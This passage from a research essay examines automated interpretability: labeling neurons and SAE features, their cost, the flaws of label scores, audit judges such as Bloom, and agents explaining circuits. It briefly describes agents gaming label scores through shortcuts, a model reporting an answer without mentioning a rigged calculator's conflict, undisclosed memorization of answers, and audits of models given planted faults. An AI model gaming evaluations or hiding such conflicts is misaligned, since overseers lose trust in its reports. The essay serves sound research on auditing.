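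Carlsmith therefore proposes to automate the empirical work first and use it to improve evaluation. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then test whether physicists from other specialties can use the model to reach those results with help from AI debates or other aids. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure whether the same aids help people find them. Agents could run many such experiments, so if Carlsmith is right, the evaluation limit is partly a shortage of labor.

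Bowkis and colleagues suggest similar experiments but are less confident about the outcome. The usual methods split a hard judgment into easier parts, some of which still require judgment. Existing methods also have no good way to combine the parts when their errors are correlated. A method that works on string theory might fail on alignment, and nobody could measure the failure directly, because that would require knowing the right answers.

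Wen and colleagues hope that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would let agents move on to problems that nobody can grade. It might, but only if the solution still works on those problems, which Bowkis and colleagues say we can't yet check.

Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that other industries need to evaluate AI work in fields like biology and have plenty of money to spend on the problem, though he admits that their solutions may arrive too late. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* adds that progress in AI capabilities eventually shows up in revenue, while progress in alignment can be judged only by fallible humans.

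### What each view expects of agents

The views differ on why human ideas should help agents. If agents mainly lack diversity, any sufficiently varied list of starting directions should be enough, even a random one, but if they lack insight, an expert's list should work better than an equally varied random list. Comparing agents with and without an expert's list can't separate these explanations, because the list supplies both diversity and insight. The table of predictions in the previous section and the later test of human ideas as seeds therefore also need to compare an expert's list with an equally varied random one.

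They also differ on how well gains will hold up on new tests. Someone who holds the labor view should expect most improvements on a well-graded problem to hold up on new data. Wentworth could accept that and still doubt that the improvements bear on superintelligence. Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect larger losses, particularly when the new test doesn't share the old one's assumptions. They suggest an exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them with agents' help. That exercise would show more about this than another dataset of the same kind.

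The hardest prediction to test is whether agents will ever formulate a problem in a new way. Wen and colleagues call some of their agents' methods "alien", but they could still understand the methods, which used familiar signals such as a model's consistency and its internal activity. Unusual combinations of known parts are some evidence of creativity but rather weak evidence of a new concept. Bowkis and colleagues expect later agents to propose whole research paradigms, along with the metrics for them. If they do, a flaw in one metric would affect all the work that optimizes it.

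Researchers could run agents on a model whose training data ends before some important concept appeared and see whether the agents arrive at it. Repeated failure would support the insight view, at least for that generation of agents. Success would weaken it, though people would judge the result with hindsight, which they won't have for a concept that is new to everyone. If agents proposed a formulation of alignment that made a surprising prediction about how models behave, and experiments confirmed the prediction, that would count against the forecast of slop much more than a breakthrough in mathematics, which the forecast already allows for.

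## Labeling neurons and features by the million

Alignment researchers have had abundant labor for labeling neurons since 2023, when models began doing it. Models have not replaced as many hours of human work for as long in any other part of the field, so labeling gives the longest record of what people did with the results.

### How a model writes a label

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical pipeline, built mainly at EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group. The researchers ran language models over 10 million tokens of text and recorded when each SAE feature activated. This step can miss features that respond to rare things. In one SAE with 131,000 features, 15% never activated, though the share fell to 5% with longer passages.

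For each feature, they then showed Llama 3.1 70B 40 short passages that activated it, with the activating words marked, and asked what the passages had in common. Labels based only on the passages with the strongest activations were often too narrow, while labels based on passages from the whole range were sometimes too broad to mean much.

Finally, a model receives the label and some new passages and predicts which of them activate the feature. In a July 2024 report, EleutherAI gave the example of a feature that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Given the label "the word stop", the model would be right about every passage that activates this feature but wrong about one that mentions a bus stop.

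### Scale and price

OpenAI presented its 2023 explanations of the neurons in GPT-2 XL as part of a plan to automate alignment research. Most of the explanations were poor, and only roughly 0.3% of them (over 1,000) scored at least 0.8, meaning that they accounted for most of the neuron's strong responses according to GPT-4's scoring. Most of those well-explained neurons were not very interesting, and people still wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found high error rates even among the most confident explanations.

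OpenAI expected the labels to improve as models did, and by some measures they soon matched human-written ones. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) labeled all 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B for Transluce, a research laboratory. They described each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, at a total cost of about $21,000. On a sample of 100 neurons, the automatic descriptions averaged a score of 0.61 and a human expert's averaged 0.55, even though the expert could revise each description to raise its score.

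The expert took 3.6 minutes per description, which would cost $9 at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid human researchers. The automatic description cost 2.3 cents, and describing SAE features became even cheaper.

| Pipeline | Units | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2023 | 307,200 neurons | 13 cents per label, from EleutherAI's estimate for earlier methods |
| EleutherAI, July 2024 | 1.5 million features (estimate) | 0.09 cents per label with Llama 3.1, 0.57 cents with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
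| Choi and colleagues, October 2024 | 458,752 neurons, two descriptions each | 2.3 cents per description, including scoring |
| Paulo and colleagues, October 2024 | 1 million features (estimate) | 0.02 cents to write a label, 0.6 cents to test it |

At the last of these prices, writing a million labels costs $200. One person working at the Transluce expert's pace would need 30 years and cost $9 million. There were also plenty of features to label, since Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4 alone.

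Testing labels now costs far more than writing them. Paulo and colleagues estimate that testing a million labels on 100 passages each costs about $6,000 to $7,000 with Llama, some 30 times the cost of writing them. Testing with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would cost roughly nine times as much as with Llama. A laboratory with a fixed budget can therefore test only a small fraction of the labels it could afford to write.

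More effort per label brought quickly diminishing returns. Choi and colleagues had a model write up to 50 descriptions of each neuron and kept the best. The average score rose rapidly over the first few descriptions and then approached a ceiling, much as expected from repeated attempts. Training the model on the best descriptions raised the ceiling. With 50 attempts, the trained model reached a score that the original would have needed 150 attempts to reach. Asking the model to reason step by step lowered its scores.

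This method describes some features badly. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model produce words about reputation, but the text that activates it follows no simple pattern. They tried a different idea, describing such features by how the model's output changed when they increased the activation. Many features that had looked meaningless made sense this way, and more labels based on the activating text would probably not have explained them.

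### Describing activations without labels

Newer systems skip parts of the pipeline. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) trains a model to label a feature from its direction in the model's internal space, without example passages. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) uses one model to describe whole activations, rather than single features, in several other models.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed another method at Anthropic. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation directly into English, so nobody has to label features afterwards. One model receives the activation h and writes a description z, and a second model tries to rebuild h from z alone. Training makes this error as small as possible:

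‖h − R(z)‖²

Here R(z) is the second model's reconstruction. Both models first train on Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. After this stage, the reconstructions account for 30–40% of the variation in activations, and further training raises this to 60–80%.

The NLA training objective rewards descriptions that identify an activation, whether or not they are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs often invent details, such as naming a particular king when the text mentions only his dynasty, and recommend reading the descriptions for their themes. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an independent version whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple classifiers were better at telling what kind of activation it was. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without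 Explaining* (2026) makes a similar criticism in its title.

### What researchers did with the labels

Transluce's interface, which lets people search a model's neurons by meaning, has one of the clearer claims to needing a label for every neuron. Choi and colleagues report that its users found previously unknown false associations behind some of Llama's known failures. For example, neurons for the Bible activated on unrelated text.

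SAE features have more reported uses, but it is less clear that these uses needed labels by the million, since a team that needs only a few features can label them by hand. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) lists studies that removed bias from a classifier, found misaligned features in a model of human preferences, and stopped a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text patterns. Each study examined a single example, and some compared SAEs with stronger alternatives than others did. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) describes a team that identified a model's hidden objective by finding features that activated on worrying prompts, then looking up training texts that activated the same features.

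In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAE features help with the practical task of detecting harmful requests. Some requests came with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The researchers compared classifiers that use one or a few SAE features with a linear probe. The probe takes a weighted sum of all the numbers in an activation and learns the weights from examples that people marked as harmful or harmless.

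The researchers expected the SAE classifiers to do better on unfamiliar data, because a few clean concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. Instead, the linear probe scored 0.999 on new datasets and new jailbreaks, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Single features mostly did much worse. Combinations of around 20 features fit the original data well but lost accuracy on the new data. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

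These classifiers don't use labels, so the result is only indirect evidence about labeling. But if no feature corresponds closely to harmful intent, labeling every feature perfectly won't create one. Smith and colleagues couldn't tell whether their SAEs had missed the concept or the model had no single concept of that kind. Either way, the remedy would be a better way to divide up activations.

The features did help them find a fault in their data. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless set turned out to contain questions. They fixed this before training the linear probe, which made the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs, because the probe might otherwise have learned the same shortcut. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found such faults about as well with simpler methods. In *Takeaways from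 our recent work on SAE probing*, the same researchers recall that promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once they found a strong alternative, even though they had wanted SAEs to win.

DeepMind's team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority after this and speculated that the field had invested too much in it, but still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring mysterious behavior. *Position* (2025) defends SAEs on similar grounds, and its full title recommends using them "to discover unknowns". This defense is reasonable, because a linear probe can only detect what people already know to look for. Harmful requests are a known target, so detecting them is a hard test for SAEs, but it is a fair test of the hope that SAEs would be useful almost everywhere.

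The best-documented discovery so far came from NLAs. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions suggested that, well before it answered, the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to look for, and find, training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response. In a separate audit of a model with a planted fault, auditing agents succeeded more often with NLAs, while SAEs did not reliably help.

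### Why there is no exact elasticity

By late 2024, the number of labels had grown from hundreds of thousands to millions, and the price of writing one had fallen several hundredfold. Documented uses of the labels grew from almost none to a handful. This suggests a low elasticity, but any exact figure would depend mostly on what counts as a use.

Suppose labels increased tenfold while uses rose from one to five. The elasticity would be ln(5)/ln(10), or about 0.70. If simpler methods could have produced three of the five, only two uses depended on the labels, and the elasticity falls to 0.30. If the original use doesn't count either, uses started from zero and the elasticity is undefined. Counting uses also gives finding a minor bug the same weight as finding a dangerous hidden objective.

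The other inputs also changed, as researchers switched from neurons to SAE features, trained better labelers and built search tools. Some uses and many failures go unpublished. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* notes that few negative results had appeared by early 2025.

The evidence is still fairly strong that writing labels was limited by labor, and that the wider effort to understand models was not held back mainly by a lack of labels. Part of the remaining difficulty is reading the labels. Choi and colleagues found that even clear descriptions add up to more data than people can use without help, and that their software for grouping related neurons sometimes failed to produce informative groups. Many labels are also vague. On Neuronpedia, a public library of labels, GPT-4o mini's label for one Llama feature is "content that provides detailed analysis or explanations", which gives a researcher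 very little to investigate.

### Labels as infrastructure

Counting discoveries may undervalue labels, because infrastructure often contributes to results without being credited. Like a library catalog, a set of labels may be useful even if nobody looks up most of its entries. Neuronpedia now hosts more than five terabytes of activations, explanations and related data, and its *Fall update* lets researchers download labels together with circuit graphs, which trace how features affect a model's answer.

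Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a graph of this kind to check an NLA's account of Opus 4.6. They gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance. The graph supported this, showing that a feature for "ends in 91" outweighed one for "ends in 92". Without labels, the graph would have shown those features only as numbered nodes. Researchers have also used existing labels to train models that label new features, another benefit that a count of discoveries would not include.

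But labels this cheap don't always have to be made in advance. At Paulo and colleagues' prices, a researcher can label the few hundred features in a graph for a few cents and test the labels for a couple of dollars. Labels also go out of date, and Neuronpedia has already used newer models to replace many of its older ones.

Search is the main exception, because finding every feature related to deception, for example, requires labeling all the features first. If mass labeling has a large hidden value, it is most likely in search. An experiment could test this by giving two groups of researchers the same model and tools, letting only one group search a complete set of labels, and comparing the faults each group finds in the model.

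## Whether the scores track the quality of labels and audits

When a laboratory uses ten times as many agents to label features or audit models, people can't recheck all the results. Another model usually scores them, so the accuracy of any estimate of labor elasticity depends on the accuracy of those scores.

### Four ways to score a label

EleutherAI's feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't" is a useful test case because some scores penalize the overly broad label "the word stop" much more than others do.

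For a simulation score, a model reads the label and predicts how strongly the feature activates on each word. The score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and real activations, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for random guesses. Suppose the test passages are "don't stop here" and "the bus stop is closed". The feature activates only on the first "stop", but the model predicts from the label that it activates on both, so the correlation over the eight words is 0.65. If the second passage had been "the train is running late", the same label would have scored 1.

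A detection score measures how well a model can use the label to pick out whole passages that activate the feature. One common measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the model's accuracy on activating passages and its accuracy on the others. If the model recognizes all 50 activating passages but wrongly accepts 25 of the 50 others because they mention bus stops, it scores ½(1 + 0.5) = 0.75. If the others were chosen at random, the score would be close to 1, because random passages rarely mention bus stops.

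Fuzzing shows the model passages with some words marked and asks whether the marked words fit the label. If the correct marks are on "stop" and the incorrect ones on random words such as "closed", the model gets everything right and scores ½(1 + 1) = 1. Paulo and colleagues, who introduced detection and fuzzing, recommend using both because a label can name the right words but the wrong contexts. Simulation costs roughly 5 to 30 times as much as either method.

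An intervention score tests the label against the feature's effects. Researchers change the feature's activation while the model generates text, then measure how much the change raises the probability that a second model assigns to the label after processing that text. If the second model gives the label "words about reputation" a probability of 1% after ordinary text and 8% after the altered text, the score is ln(0.08) − ln(0.01), or about 2.08. Comparisons between features should use interventions of equal strength, because a strong enough intervention makes the model produce the same few words every time, and such output is easy to describe.

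Paulo and colleagues found that features with low fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores on average. Their reputation feature had a detection score of 0.6, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing, although its effect on the output was easy to describe. Agents could therefore improve labels a lot on one score without improving them on another.

### What the label scores miss

The scores agree with human ratings to some extent. Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate 81 labels against passages of text. The Spearman correlation between these ratings and the scores was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. But the raters, like the scoring methods, judged labels against particular passages, so they could easily miss errors that those passages didn't reveal.

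Such errors were common in OpenAI's explanations of GPT-2 neurons. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Jing Huang and colleagues sampled 300 explanations with simulation scores of at least 0.8. They wrote sentences containing words that fit each explanation and checked whether the neuron activated. A neuron labeled "days of the week", for example, responded to a Wednesday but not to a Thursday. They also searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron and checked whether the explanation covered them. Only 64% of the predicted activations occurred (precision), and the explanations covered only 50% of the actual activations (recall).

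OpenAI calculated its scores on ten passages per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that activates only on "2000" but is labeled "years 2000 and 2001". If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the five random passages have only a 0.5% chance of exposing the mistake. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) supports this criticism. In its ranking of 17 metrics on GPT-2 small, correlation ranked first in its ordinary form but fifteenth when calculated on a mixture of top and random passages.

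Huang and colleagues also found a correlation of −0.1 between the simulation score and their own measure of accuracy. But all 300 explanations had high simulation scores, so this is weak evidence about whether the score can separate good explanations from terrible ones. They got a more worrying result when they replaced the values of neurons that supposedly represented a concept, such as years, and checked whether the model's answers changed accordingly. On most tasks, choosing neurons by their explanations worked about as well as choosing them at random.

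One remedy is to test labels on near misses. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes an agent whose labels are tested on two sets of new prompts, one that should activate the feature and one of near misses, which are close in meaning but should not activate it. The score is the harmonic mean of the success rates on the two sets. If only 40% of prompts containing "stop" activate our feature and none of the near misses do, the label "the word stop" scores 2 × 0.4 × 1 / (0.4 + 1), or 0.57.

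A scorer can also do well without reading the label. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Xupeng Chen (2026) examined 1,001 fuzzing runs covering 500 features on Neuronpedia. In 91% of the activating passages, the strongest activation was exactly in the middle. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the labels. Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software. Under more cautious assumptions about the marks, the rule reached 0.880 and was no longer clearly better than the models.

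The language models rarely seemed to use this shortcut, although only 16 items per model could reveal it. The result for a small scorer that Chen trained on the stored passages is more concerning, because the same kind of model trained without labels reached 83% of that scorer's score. An agent that hill-climbs on such data could also find the shortcut. The labels did contain real information. On ordinary passages without the shortcut, one scorer reached a correlation of 0.331 with the correct labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones.

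Even an accurate label may describe something unimportant. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced the parameters of Pythia language models with random numbers, so that the models had learned nothing. They then trained SAEs on these models and had Llama 3.1 70B label and score 100 features from each SAE. In the larger models (up to 6.9 billion parameters), the fuzzing scores were often close to those for trained models. Scores fell to about chance in a control where each word's representation changed randomly every time the word appeared, so the scorer wasn't approving everything.

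Features of the random models tended to activate on one or a few specific tokens, and labels for them can be correct. In the trained models, later layers had features that responded to a wider range of tokens, but the label scores mostly didn't reflect this difference. A high label score is therefore poor evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned. Because the features did differ, Heap and colleagues don't conclude that SAEs learn nothing from trained models.

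*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) randomized part of the SAE instead. In the version that did best, each feature's direction had to stay close to its random starting direction (cosine similarity of at least 0.8). This version's label score was 0.87, compared with 0.90 for normal SAEs, and it did about as well at editing facts in the model's output (0.73, compared with 0.72). It could still learn by adjusting its directions slightly, so the result is weaker evidence against normal SAEs than it seems. With completely fixed random directions, the editing score fell to around 0.6.

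They also made artificial data from 3,200 known features, so they could count what an SAE had missed, which is rarely possible. Three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the features while explaining 71% of the variation in the data. Labeling everything such an SAE found would still leave over 90% of the real features unlabeled, and no label score would show this.

Scores also vary for reasons unrelated to quality. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored around 250 features repeatedly, changing one part of the procedure at a time. When they changed only the example passages, drawing new ones from the same collection, they estimated that stable differences between features accounted for at most 18% of the variation in detection scores and roughly none in simulation scores. The top ten features in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another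 about as much as they would by chance.

Average scores were much steadier, so an average over many labels can still be useful when a ranking of individual features is mostly noise. Fuzzing was also sensitive to harmless rewording of the labels, even though fuzzing scores had matched human judgments best in the earlier test by Paulo and colleagues. This suggests that agreement with people on one sample doesn't guarantee a reliable score.

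### Scoring an audit

An audit report is harder to score than a label because it makes a claim about how a model would behave in situations that may never have arisen. Anthropic's Bloom measures how often a model shows a behavior a researcher has described. One agent writes scenarios that might provoke the behavior, another acts them out with the model, and a judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of transcripts that score at least 7.

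To test the judge in *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) scored 40 transcripts by hand, covering 12 behaviors. Claude Opus 4.1's scores correlated best with the human scores (Spearman 0.86), followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5's (0.75). With 40 transcripts, the usual 95% interval around 0.86 runs from roughly 0.75 to 0.92, so the ranking of the two judges is fairly uncertain. Gupta and colleagues had also improved the judge's instructions by studying these models' mistakes, and they think this probably helped the two models.

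A further test compared ordinary models with versions that had secret instructions to behave oddly. Bloom separated the two for nine of ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model did about as often as the altered one. This is good evidence that Bloom can detect frequent, fairly obvious behavior, but a fault that appears once in 10,000 conversations is much harder to find.

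The scores also depended on which agent conducted the conversation. One quirk made the model increasingly peppy as a conversation went on. The altered and ordinary models differed by only about 1 point when GPT-5 was the conversation partner, but by about 6 points with other agents. A laboratory that switched to a better agent could therefore measure a higher rate of a fault even though the audited model hadn't changed.

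A correlation with human scores also doesn't show how many of a judge's flags are wrong. Suppose a judge catches 90% of bad transcripts and wrongly flags 2% of good ones. If 2,000 of 10,000 transcripts are bad, it flags 1,800 bad ones and 160 good ones, so 92% of its flags are correct. If only 20 are bad, it flags 18 bad ones and about 200 good ones, so only 8% are correct. Researchers often validate judges on sets with many bad transcripts, but an audit of a well-behaved model is closer to the second case.

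A high agreement rate can hide this problem, because a judge that called every transcript good would be right 99.8% of the time in the second case. For labels, *C²R* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini agreed with people 97.3% of the time, but that the correlation was only 0.74.

Even perfect checking of every flag doesn't show how many faults a model has in total. If an audit confirms 18 faults, the model could have 20 or 200. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that there is usually no ground truth for how common a behavior is. Bloom does produce a rate, but it is measured over scenarios an agent wrote to provoke the behavior, which may have little to do with what users do.

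A method ecologists use to count fish in a lake could help a little in estimating the total number of faults. If one auditing team finds 12 faults, another finds 10, and 5 are the same, a simple estimate of the total is 12 × 10 / 5 = 24. This assumes that the teams search independently and that every fault is equally easy to find, but copies of one model tend to find the same easy faults. If that raised the overlap to 8, the estimate would fall to 15, and the audit would look more complete because the teams tended to miss the same faults.

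### How an imperfect score distorts elasticity

A score can be inaccurate and still give the right elasticity. If a third of the labels that pass a test are wrong, and this share is the same with 10 agents as with 100, then passing labels and correct labels grow by the same percentage. The trouble starts when the error changes with the amount of labor. As an approximation,

measured elasticity = a × true elasticity + b

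where a is the percentage change in the score when useful output rises by 1%, and b is the percentage change in the score when labor rises by 1% but useful output stays the same. For a perfect proxy metric, a is 1 and b is 0.

Suppose a laboratory goes from 10 labeling agents to 100 and counts the labels that pass a detection test. The larger team tries many wordings and learns that a label naming a common word usually passes, because the random comparison passages rarely contain that word. Passing labels rise from 1,000 to 5,000, but correct labels rise only from 800 to 1,600. The laboratory therefore measures an elasticity of 0.70 when the true value is 0.30. In this example, a is 1 and b is 0.40.

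Suppose another laboratory has 1,000 features and uses the tenfold increase in labor to improve their labels. The number of labels that survive near-miss tests doubles from 400 to 800, so the true elasticity is again 0.30. But the laboratory tracks the average detection score on easy passages, which rises only from 0.95 to 0.97. It measures an elasticity of about 0.01 and concludes that the extra labor was useless. Here b is 0 and a is only about 0.03.

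| Laboratory | Measure | 10 agents | 100 agents | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Labels that pass the detection test | 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.70 |
| First | Correct labels | 800 | 1,600 | 0.30 |
| Second | Average detection score | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Second | Labels that survive near-miss tests | 400 | 800 | 0.30 |

The unit of measurement also matters when nobody games the test. In the second laboratory, the error rate fell from 5% to 3%. Described as a 40% reduction in errors, this looks much larger than it does as a two-point gain in accuracy. An elasticity compares percentage changes, so it needs a measure with a meaningful zero, such as a count of correct results.

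If the judge in an audit wrongly flags 2% of good transcripts, auditing ten times as many transcripts will produce roughly ten times as many false alarms. An elasticity calculated from the number of flags would then be near 1 even if the additional transcripts revealed no new faults.

### What a metric needs to support a claim about labor

Most importantly, the error rate must stay the same as labor increases. People can check this by judging a random sample of results from each level of labor, without knowing which level each came from. Transluce's expert needed 3.6 minutes per description, so judging 100 labels from each of two levels would take about 12 hours at that rate. Those 200 labels are more than enough to detect a drop in the share of correct labels from 80% to 32%, as in the first laboratory. For audits, the sample must include transcripts that the judge did not flag, or the check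 will miss a change in the number of overlooked faults.

The metric should also beat a control that can't reflect real quality. Chen recommends reporting the score of the best rule that ignores the labels alongside every label score, and Heap and colleagues recommend comparisons with randomized models. Without such a comparison, readers can't tell whether a score of 0.85 is good.

The score must have room to rise, and researchers should rely on the score from a held-out test. In one case from later experiments on measurable alignment failures, benchmark scores kept improving after audit scores had stopped. The judge, the conversation agent and the example passages must also stay the same across levels of labor, or researchers may mistake a change in measurement for progress.

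Scoring an audit requires knowing how many faults there are to find. Researchers can get that number by planting faults, and they can score agents' explanations of circuits by comparing them with published expert analyses. But both methods replace real unknown problems with ones that people already understand.

A metric could meet all these conditions and still reward correct labels for features nobody needs, like many in random networks. A claim about useful output therefore also needs evidence that better scores lead to better results on a task people care about, such as finding the cause of a model's strange behavior or predicting what it will do in a new situation.

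## Interpretability agents compared with expert circuit analyses

A model can label a feature in one pass, but working out what a component of a circuit does usually takes several experiments, each chosen based on the results of the last. Circuit analysis is therefore a good test of whether more agent labor on the same problem produces a better answer. Experts have also published explanations of several circuits, which researchers can compare with the agents' answers.

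### How an agent explains a circuit

The best-known circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", for which GPT-2 small predicts "Mary". Researchers first find the components that matter, and software now does much of this search. Most of the components are attention heads, which move information from one word to another, and some are MLPs, which process each word separately. The researchers then have to work out what each component does. In this circuit, some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from "John", and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the end of the sentence.

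The agent that Haklay and colleagues built has three main tools for this second job. The first shows which earlier words a head attends to. The second, the logit lens, shows which words a component's output makes more likely. The third, patching, replaces a component's output with its output from a different sentence.

In one run, the agent began with results showing that an attention head put over 80% of its attention on the person who wasn't giving anything. It wrote five hypotheses, including that the head finds the recipient of a gift, that it finds whoever isn't acting, and that it just follows word order. To choose between them, the agent tried sentences with "talked to" instead of "gave", reversed the names, and added a third person. It concluded that the head picks out recipients when they are people but not when they are companies.

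Agents of this kind go back to *FIND* (2023), which tested whether language models could explain unknown functions by experimenting on them, and found many they couldn't explain. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAIA, an agent with a fuller set of tools. MAIA used GPT-4V to study neurons in vision models by generating and editing images. For example, it could add antelope horns to a picture of a horse and check whether the neuron responded. In MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models*, Rott Shaham contrasted this approach with existing methods that label data in a single pass.

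MAIA's descriptions predicted neurons' responses better than those from MILAN, an older single-pass labeler, and were often as good as those of human experts with the same tools. But MILAN was a different and more specialized model, so the comparison doesn't show how much of MAIA's advantage came from running experiments and how much came from its underlying model, GPT-4V. People also had to steer MAIA away from looking only for confirming evidence and from drawing conclusions from a few images.

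### More work on each component

Haklay and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by running Claude Opus 4.1 with and without the ability to choose experiments. They used six published analyses of circuits with 8 to 64 components. The agent that could choose experiments made 6,382 tool calls over three runs, averaging 14.2 calls and 4.5 rounds per component. The one-shot version received results from all the tools on ten sentences and had to answer immediately.

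GPT-5 judged each explanation by matching it to one of the roles in the published analysis. Claude also grouped the components by role, and Haklay and colleagues compared these groups with the experts' groups. The agent and the one-shot version did about equally well, and both came fairly close to the experts without consistently matching them.

This gives a rough labor elasticity within a task, with the model held fixed. If the elasticity were 0.2, 4.5 times as many rounds would raise output by about 35%, for example from 60% of components explained correctly to 81%. Haklay and colleagues found no consistent gain, so the measured elasticity is close to zero. But rounds are a crude unit of labor, because the one-shot version had more results to read in its single round, and people had decided which experiments to include. The figure also doesn't measure the effect of using more agents to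 analyze more circuits.

### Why the published answers are a weak test

When agents are scored against published expert analyses, they can lose points for correct answers if the published ones are wrong. Experts had described one attention head in Pythia-160M as a "previous-token" head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently support this. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages of ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. The label is therefore at best incomplete, although 42% is still a strong tendency and the head may behave more regularly on the original task.

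They found a similar problem in a circuit that tracks which object is in which box. The published analysis describes 40 attention heads as fetching the correct object. In a test on 500 examples, 28 of the 40 attended most to that object less than half the time, including one that attended most to it only 2% of the time.

Claude had also memorized at least one of the answers. Without running any experiments, it could list the heads in the Mary and John circuit and what they do. GPT-5, the judge, had memorized parts of the analysis too. The memorization would have been easy to miss, because Claude didn't mention recognizing the task during its analysis, usually avoided the original terminology and still made mistakes.

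To see whether Claude was relying on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with randomly shuffled versions of themselves:

(1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

For both the agent and the one-shot version, accuracy barely changed up to α = 0.7 but fell substantially above that, so memory alone can't explain their performance. The stability at lower noise is harder to interpret. A head that puts 87% of its attention on one name would still show 26% there at α = 0.7. That might be recognizable if it recurred across sentences while the noise varied, but it would also be easier to find for someone who already knew what to look for.

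Claude said it didn't recognize the box task, then described roughly the right algorithm. It could do this without remembering the circuit because there are few sensible ways to look up what is in a box.

The scoring is also coarse. The judge only has to match each explanation to one of the circuit's published roles, and each circuit has between two and seven. In the circuit with two roles, one role belongs only to attention heads and the other only to MLPs, so even a vague explanation could be enough. If the agent correctly discovers that a name mover head ignores companies, it gets no more credit than if it had said only that the head copies names.

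Memorization and guessing raise the scores of both the one-shot version and the agent, and coarse scoring and wrong reference answers can hide improvements from further experiments. These faults probably make the measured elasticity too low, but the elasticity could still be low on a better test.

### Swapping components instead of asking experts

Haklay and colleagues therefore proposed a score that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, replacing one with the other should barely change the model's predictions. A head has one set of weights that determines where it attends (KQ) and another that determines what it passes on (OV). They swapped each set separately and defined the distance between two heads as

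d = ½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much a swap changes the model's probabilities for the next word. It is zero if nothing changes.

They then calculated a silhouette score for the agent's groups. A head's score is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is its average distance to the other heads in its group and b is its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. For example, a = 0.2 and b = 0.3 give a score of 0.33. A negative score suggests that the head belongs in another group. The table shows average scores for the five circuits they tested this way.

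| Circuit | Random groups | Experts | Agent | One-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Colors of objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both versions beat random grouping, but the agent beat the one-shot version on only two of the five circuits. This result is more convincing evidence than the comparison with experts that extra rounds help little, because a mistake in the published analysis can't affect it. But results varied a lot between runs, so a small gain could have gone unnoticed.

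Extra labor might be better used to run the agent many times and keep the grouping with the highest score. The agent's best grouping for the acronym circuit scored 0.30, above the experts' 0.16. Some of that advantage is luck from choosing the highest of many scores. But on four of the five circuits, groupings with higher scores also tended to agree better with the experts.

The score doesn't evaluate the explanations. An agent could group the heads perfectly and describe every group wrongly.

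### Circuits with known answers

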